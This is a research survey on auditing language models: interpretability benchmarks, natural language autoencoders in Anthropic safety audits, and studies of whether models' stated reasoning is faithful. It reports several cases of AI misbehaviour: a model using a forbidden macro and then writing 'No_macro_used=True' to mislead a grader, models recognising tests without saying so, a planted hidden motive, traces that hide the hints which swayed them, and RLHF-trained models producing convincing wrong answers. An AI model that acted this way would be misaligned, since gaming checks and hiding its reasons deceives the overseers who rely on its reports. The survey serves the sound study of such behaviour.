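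A third of the models were trained to explain the true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to explain a false rule that shared no fields with the true one. In the policy example, the true rule might depend on low oversight, switched-off logging and a high risk estimate. A model trained to explain the true rule would cite those fields, while one trained to explain a false rule would give the same answer but cite the user's lack of authorization, the complexity of the request and the user's low trust score.

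An investigator then saw ten cases with the model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more. The investigator was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based on the evidence, and GPT-4.1 applied it. Some investigators saw only the ten cases. Others also received either the output of one internal method for those cases or the model's own explanation. To get the explanation, the researchers started the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and let the model continue.

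| Evidence besides the ten cases | No explanation trained | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

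The figures are percentages of correct predictions, each with a margin of about 2 points either way. The plain gradient works as it does in heat maps, but with the words of each field in place of pixels. Relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens decodes each layer's output as if it came from the last layer, to show which words it makes most likely. Circuit tracing maps how internal features feed into one another to produce the answer.

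When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were absent or false, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and none of the others gave a reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues tried several other ways of choosing which sparse autoencoder features to show the investigator, and the results were much the same.

Believing a false explanation lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on average, probably because the investigator could also look at the ten cases. But an investigator of a real model doesn't know which column of the table applies. Accuracy varied by only 1 point across the three columns with relevance patching, compared with almost 9 points with the model's own explanation.

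### The elicitation confounder

The three kinds of training address a flaw in many earlier tests. Suppose an investigator can chat with a model and also has a tool for inspecting its activations, and finds the hidden rule. The tool may get the credit even though the model would have revealed the rule to anyone who asked. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on how much a tool can contribute:

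gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here D is the set of observed cases, V is the model's own explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new case and Y is the model's answer to it. I measures how much W adds to what someone can already infer about Y from D, V and X. If W adds nothing, the gain is zero, even if the output looks impressive. If I is 0.02 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), even an ideal investigator can gain at most 10 percentage points.

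The tool must therefore be compared with the best that people can do without it. In Pando, a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases, and combined their votes, reached 78.5% for the models with false explanations. Relevance patching, the best method that looked inside the model, reached 78.7%. The program was designed for rules that are decision trees, and investigators of real models would not know the form of the rule, but in this test that knowledge helped about as much as looking inside the model.

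### Why gradients helped, and how far the result goes

Prediction accuracy understates what investigators learned from the gradient-based methods, because an investigator may identify the right fields but miss the exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well each investigator named the fields in the rule, counting both omissions and false additions. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 62% to 78%. With rules that used four fields, it raised the score from 34% to 57%, but raised prediction accuracy only from 57% to 61%. The gain in accuracy was largest, at about 10 points, with three observed cases rather than ten.

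The researchers then analysed the scores that the methods gave to individual fields in the car models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Which field it was (colour or brand, for example) accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so the logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading about. Scores from the sparse autoencoder features carried almost no information about which fields mattered. These results make it less likely that GPT-5.1 failed to understand good evidence, though that remains possible for circuit tracing, whose output was so long that the researchers had to cut it to fit.

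Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, search for a better method. Over about 25 hours and 78 experiments, it combined relevance patching with candidate rules and more careful checking. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, with a slightly larger gain in naming the right fields. The agent found no new source of information inside the models.

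These results all come from small models with artificial rules, clearly named fields and ten cases chosen at random, whereas a human auditor would choose each question based on the last answer. The sparse autoencoders were ready-made for the original Gemma model and had not been trained on the altered models' activations, so they may have lacked features for the new rules. Their failure is stronger evidence against using ready-made autoencoders for this job than against sparse autoencoders in general.

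Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to work in real audits. That is reasonable but not certain. A 2-billion-parameter model may store a rule learned in light retraining differently from how a much larger model stores something learned over its whole training, so either the gradients' success or the other methods' failure might not carry over.

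## Plain-English readings of a model's internal state in safety audits

Most of the internal methods in Pando produce scores, word lists or diagrams that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic's public announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a method that turns activations into English. Anthropic had already used the method in pre-deployment safety audits of two of its own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

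### From an activation to English and back

An autoencoder squeezes its input into a more compact form and then tries to rebuild the input from that form. In a sparse autoencoder the compact form is a short list of active features. In a natural language autoencoder it is a passage of English, called a description below. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

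1. The researchers run text through the original model and save its activation h at one token (a word or part of a word), usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the model, receives h in the place where a word would normally go, with an instruction to describe it. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy without the later layers, reads only this description and produces a new activation, ĥ.
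4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The quantity that training reduces is the average squared distance between the two activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and h̄, and 0.2 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

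The reconstructor learns by regression, since its output can be compared with the correct activation. The verbalizer has no correct description to imitate at this stage, so it learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error more likely.

### Why the sentences need not be true

The formula compares only lists of numbers, so it doesn't measure whether a description is accurate. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for cheese soup" whenever an activation came from a text about tax law, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words into a tax-law activation. The error would be as small as if the verbalizer had written "tax law". In some of the early experiments, the FVE kept rising even as the descriptions became garbled.

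Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable in two ways. First, they give both copies of the model, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, a warm start before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model is "thinking about" at the point where each snippet breaks off. Claude sees only the text, not the activations. Both copies then train on pairs of activations and guesses, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Second, during reinforcement learning, they penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from the style it has learned. The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

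They also checked whether the verbalizer's English contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against a code, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, since a false description is still false after it is paraphrased or translated.

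There is some evidence that training makes the descriptions more informative. On five tasks where the researchers could predict what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more useful as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the increase in Opus 4.6's score from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

### Faults traced in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model replied in Russian, plain-English descriptions of its internal state referred to Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, while references to other foreign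 languages stayed near zero.

The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign-language prompts into English for training but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs. This finding has the best support of all the audit findings, because the faulty data exists regardless of what the verbalizer wrote. Retraining the model without that data would test the cause more directly.

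In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The plain-English descriptions of its internal state suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and reused it. An attribution graph, the map that circuit tracing produces, supported this account. It showed that a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem and outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool.

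The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph confirms where 491 came from, but not whether "deception" accurately described anything in the model.

A finding about Claude Mythos Preview is harder to assess. The model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions of its internal state contained reasoning about misleading a grader, none of which appeared in the model's own text. The researchers followed up with a toy task on a different model, Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the background instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the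 reward.

To test whether the descriptions had captured the cause, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation, a technique called steering. This produced odd answers more often than a random change did. The same technique made the model end a couplet with "mouse" instead of "rabbit" about half the time. So the edited part of the description corresponded to something that influences the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in the public version of Opus 4.6. A toy task on one model is also only indirect evidence about what another model was doing with its macro.

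### Unspoken recognition of a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the uses of this research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it recognised they were tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they usually notice it only when the model mentions it.

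In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle will replace it and that Kyle is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the plain-English descriptions of its internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

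To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the description for each token. They counted a transcript if at least one description showed awareness of a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

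Another comparison used 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions. The measure flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor, though with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed something that should affect that belief. One check compared tests with real use. In another, they steered the model with the difference between its activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a matching prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away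 from awareness lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks are better evidence for comparisons between tests than for the percentages themselves. Reading more than 50 descriptions per transcript would raise the percentages, and the researchers call the rule arbitrary. The grading is also generous in places. For example, it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model could recognise a benchmark's format without suspecting that it is being tested.

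The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model openly said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions revealed that suspicion. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens sampled from a response several thousand tokens long, so they will often miss the relevant sentence. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open mention contained no sign of awareness. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the descriptions therefore has little reason to conclude that the model did not recognise the test.

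### A model with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model whose motive they already knew. Other researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it expected to be favoured by reward models, the systems that score answers during training. As a result, it developed odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The training also taught it to conceal the motive behind these habits, which an AI auditor had to discover.

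Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The elicitation confounder is less of a worry in this comparison because the auditors without an autoencoder could also question the model. The autoencoder clearly helped, but auditors who had it still failed at least 85% of the time.

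The researchers also trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that auditors of an unfamiliar model would lack. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. When the auditor could search the pretraining data, which included planted documents about these biases, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

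### How often the descriptions are wrong

Claims about the text the model was reading are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and compare each one with the text. About 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of those that named a person, source or other entity and 24% of those about specific details, such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage.

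The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Given these results, Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, and try to confirm a finding by other means before fully trusting it. This is sensible for claims about the text, but nobody has comparable error rates for claims about the model's reasoning, because there is no text to check those claims against.

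### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They used Anthropic's published code to train several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The autoencoders differed only in those guesses.

In one case, the researchers ended every guess with a declaration that Carthage must be destroyed, a saying associated with the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated the declaration. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. In another case, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the text of its guesses, to make it harder to remove. Carthage appeared in only 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. The researchers attribute this to the length limit on descriptions, since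 words unrelated to the particular activation take up space that could be used to help rebuild it.

False statements that varied with the text were much more durable. For the third autoencoder, Claude had to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, it wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored the trained verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for claims that were partly right.

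| Claude's guesses | FVE after the warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Accurate claims after the warm start | Accurate claims after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version with the false start ended up explaining nearly as much variance as the normal version, but by this scoring 99.3% of its claims were still wrong. Even in the normal version, claims became less accurate during reinforcement learning while reconstructions improved.

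The researchers propose two reasons why false descriptions can work so well, and both may be correct. First, a small amount of truth may carry most of the information. Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly even when it had to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of the normal guesses, which describes that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and kings for texts about politics, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the invention.

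The experiment covered one small, dated model and used 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more accurate claims, although its FVE was lower, at about 0.61. Different models judged the two sets of claims under different instructions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. No real audit would start from deliberate falsehoods, so the 99.3% result is closer to a null control than to an estimate of the error rate in practice. An autoencoder that almost always produces false claims can score 0.68, so an FVE of 0.70 is not evidence that the claims are true.

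### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction could not show that an explanation is correct, even if the descriptions contained fewer mistakes. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The link to those words identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it, while the added clause is a claim about what the activation does. Deleting that clause, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction score. If the new wording did change the rebuilt activation, the score would depend on how close it was to the original, not on whether the claim was true.

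In an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and a feature for Texas was active as it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as predicted. Unlike a reconstruction score, this experiment tested a prediction that would probably have failed if the feature had not represented Texas.

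Šekrst and Geld recognise that Anthropic doesn't treat a good reconstruction as proof, but they object that corroboration works best where it is least needed. Researchers can inspect training data to explain why a model replied in the wrong language, but if a production model has a hidden goal, they have no record of it to check against. On evaluation awareness, they accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three of Anthropic's checks in the same way as a belief about being tested.

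They are right about this, and the SWE-bench description shows that the alternative is realistic. How much it matters depends on what the auditor has to decide. To judge whether a test result will carry over to real use, an auditor can suppress the state and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves, the original result was unreliable, whether the state was a belief or a reaction to formatting. The wording matters more when the auditor suspects a hidden goal. "The model is trying to mislead the grader" and "the model has registered that there is a grader" call for different responses, and the result of a single steering experiment could fit both.

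Reading for recurring themes does not solve this problem either. The verbalizer might mention deception at ten tokens in a row because the model is deceiving somebody, because the text is about deception, or because the verbalizer learned to do so from Claude's guesses.

Šekrst and Geld would keep using the method to generate hypotheses, but with conditions. They say auditors should test a sample of the claims about what activations do by intervening on the model, and report those claims separately from the ones that only identify the activation. Auditors should also publish the error rate for checkable claims and treat it as the minimum to expect for the rest. For the interventions, Šekrst and Geld suggest Anthropic's own editing technique, in which an auditor changes a clause and rebuilds the activation. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score doesn't support the clause. If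 it changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as expected from the clause.

This would take little effort, but it has a weakness that they themselves point out in the toy task with even numbers. The difference between "reward" and "penalty" may act on the model like a new instruction, which would change its behaviour even if the original description had misstated what the activation was doing.

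### The evidence behind a "low" risk rating

Readings of activations are only part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the company's alignment assessment makes severe undetected misalignment unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize that they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the overall risk rating rose from "very low" to "low".

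In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

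The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in March, it had also used its own measurements of the model. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but made no redactions. If METR's reasoning is correct, the "low" rating will become harder to defend as models grow more capable, unless the evidence about their aims improves.

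Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

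Lindsey gives two practical reasons for examining a model's internal state. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Investigations of real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems, also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so good behaviour in tested situations is a weaker guide to behaviour in untested ones.

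The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly, but natural language autoencoders require too much computation to do this on a large scale. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing a single layer's activations for every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to read.

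## Reasoning that language models write to support their answers

The text a language model writes is much easier to read than its activations, and it is the only explanation most users ever see. Both reasoning traces and reasons given after the answer can omit or misstate what led the model to that answer. They can also contain steps that are false or do not support the conclusion.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model which planet has the shortest day: Earth, Jupiter, Mars or Saturn. The model correctly answers Jupiter. The researcher then repeats the question but adds, "A Stanford professor who is an expert in astronomy believes the answer is Saturn." This time the model answers Saturn and writes in its reasoning, "Spinning faster makes a planet flatter. Saturn is the flattest of the four, so it must spin fastest and have the shortest day."

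This trace is an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer, because it leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer. The argument is also invalid, since Saturn is the flattest of the four because of its low density, and Jupiter spins faster. If the trace had been "I'm not sure, so I'll go with the professor", it would have been accurate but still a weak reason for a wrong answer. And if the professor had named Jupiter, a model that couldn't work out the answer might have written a flawless argument for Jupiter without mentioning the professor.

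### The hint test

In the hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, then check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so if the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change. Researchers can infer this without knowing anything else about how the model works.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these changed the models' answers although the explanations never mentioned them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits them with this method. Anthropic's 2025 study applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning traces before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the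 time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led the models to exploit hints more often for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the test on 12 open models in 2026, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if it switched to the hinted option. The measure is then

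disclosure rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces. Young also tried a second method, which searched for keywords and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
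| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor row is so large because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A trace that began "The professor thinks it's Saturn, but let me check" and then argued from flatness could be counted by the search but not by Claude. Claude's method is closer to measuring what a reader wants to know, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion.

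By Claude's judgement, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. This doesn't show that models now disclose their reasons more often, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

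Chance also affects the rates. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and they object to treating single runs as definitive. Each hint in Young's study appeared in 5,976 runs. If 6% of answers changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a third of those landed on the hinted option by luck, the test would wrongly count about 120 answers as influenced, even though there was no influence to disclose. Those 120 would matter little for the stolen answer key, but they would be a sizeable part of the 650 cases in the first row, which has the lowest disclosure rate.

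Readers who see only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Reasons planted in the trace

A trace that omits one influence may still contain reasoning that affects the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open models for lists in which one item nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, then inserted into the trace a reason to leave that item out. The extreme reason for omitting Einstein was that he was human and the model hated humans, and the milder one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

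Without an insertion, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. That rate fell to between 8% and 26% with the extreme reason, and to between 7% and 44% with the milder reason. So the models were using the trace, at least when it contained a direct instruction like this.

The researchers next asked the models why they had left the item out.

| Model | Expected item still listed, extreme reason | Planted reason disclosed, extreme | Expected item still listed, milder reason | Planted reason disclosed, milder |
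| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

When the models' explanations did not disclose the planted reason, they usually gave an unrelated one. For example, Einstein's omission from a list was justified as a way to cover a range of scientific fields, which is a reasonable argument but was not the actual reason for leaving him out.

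These disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question after every answer, including those that still named Einstein, and they counted a disclosure only if the model both restated the planted reason and presented it as its own. Including unchanged answers affects DeepSeek-R1's rate most, because that model often kept the expected item, but it cannot explain why Qwen3-235B disclosed the milder reason four times as often as the extreme one. The trace is a better place to investigate an odd answer than the model's later account of it.

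### How wrong answers get convincing arguments

A model that has to defend a particular answer will usually produce reasons for it, as GPT-4V did for the melanoma label. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They gave models a question and a wrong answer, and told them to convince an audience that the answer was "definitely correct".

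In one problem, the first sentence described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4 had to argue that the relation was "neutral", meaning that the first neither implies nor contradicts the second. It wrote that the second sentence was accurate but incomplete as a summary, since it left out the clothes and the path. This is true but irrelevant, because a sentence can follow from another without repeating every detail. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the persuasion techniques, found this kind of reframing in more than 90% of explanations for such problems.

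The researchers also asked people to rate how convincing they found wrong answers to common-sense questions, before and after reading an explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's. The first ratings should have been similar for all three models, since people hadn't yet seen any explanation, but they differed by up to 0.78. That is more than the largest gain, so the figures are poor evidence that GPT-4's explanations were the most persuasive. The wrong answers were also deliberately close to right, such as the answer that governments sometimes have too much "trouble".

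Training might lead a chatbot to defend wrong answers even though nobody tells it to in ordinary use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of errors that sound right, this training can reward the model for producing them.

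In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
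| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks. Afterward, the story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try. Its reward was a stand-in for human approval, based on how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study. These failures were in the arguments the models presented, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether those arguments matched how the models had reached their answers.

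Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. They examined the experiment's code, reran part of it, and found that the program had cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but had no way to check whether the answer was right.

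Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model that could fit them. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had in the original study. That pattern was also absent when they used the shortened stories with the newer model, although accuracy stayed close to chance, so the original result did not depend only on the shortened stories. They reran only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation.

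The human results are still valid measurements of those particular models, but they are weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They fit the narrower conclusion that rewarding approval encourages convincing errors when the evaluator cannot check the answer. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

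### Predicting what the model will do next

The hint test also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that is no longer swayed by hints gives no influenced answers to examine. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether explanations help somebody predict a model's answers to similar questions, as they should if they report how the model decides.

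For example, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then has to guess what the first model will answer for another patient, taken from the same medical records, who differs in at most two characteristics. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

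gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is a gain of 11% to 37% by the formula. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. The average gain was 43% for diabetes predictions and 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

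Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle is a reasonable argument for continuing straight, so nobody could have found the problem from the argument alone. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

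Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Sarkar's argument that a language model produces an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it made its prediction. If so, any sensible explanation of the same answer should help a predictor just as much, even if it came from another model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanations with ones from other model families, using only models that had given the same answer.

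| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than outside ones in every family, even when the outside explainer was a stronger model. This includes Gemma 3, whose models do not write a reasoning trace that could have helped with the explanations. The result is evidence against the strict form of Sarkar's argument. But the outside explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from similarities in how different models respond to such cases, and only a small part from information a model has about itself.

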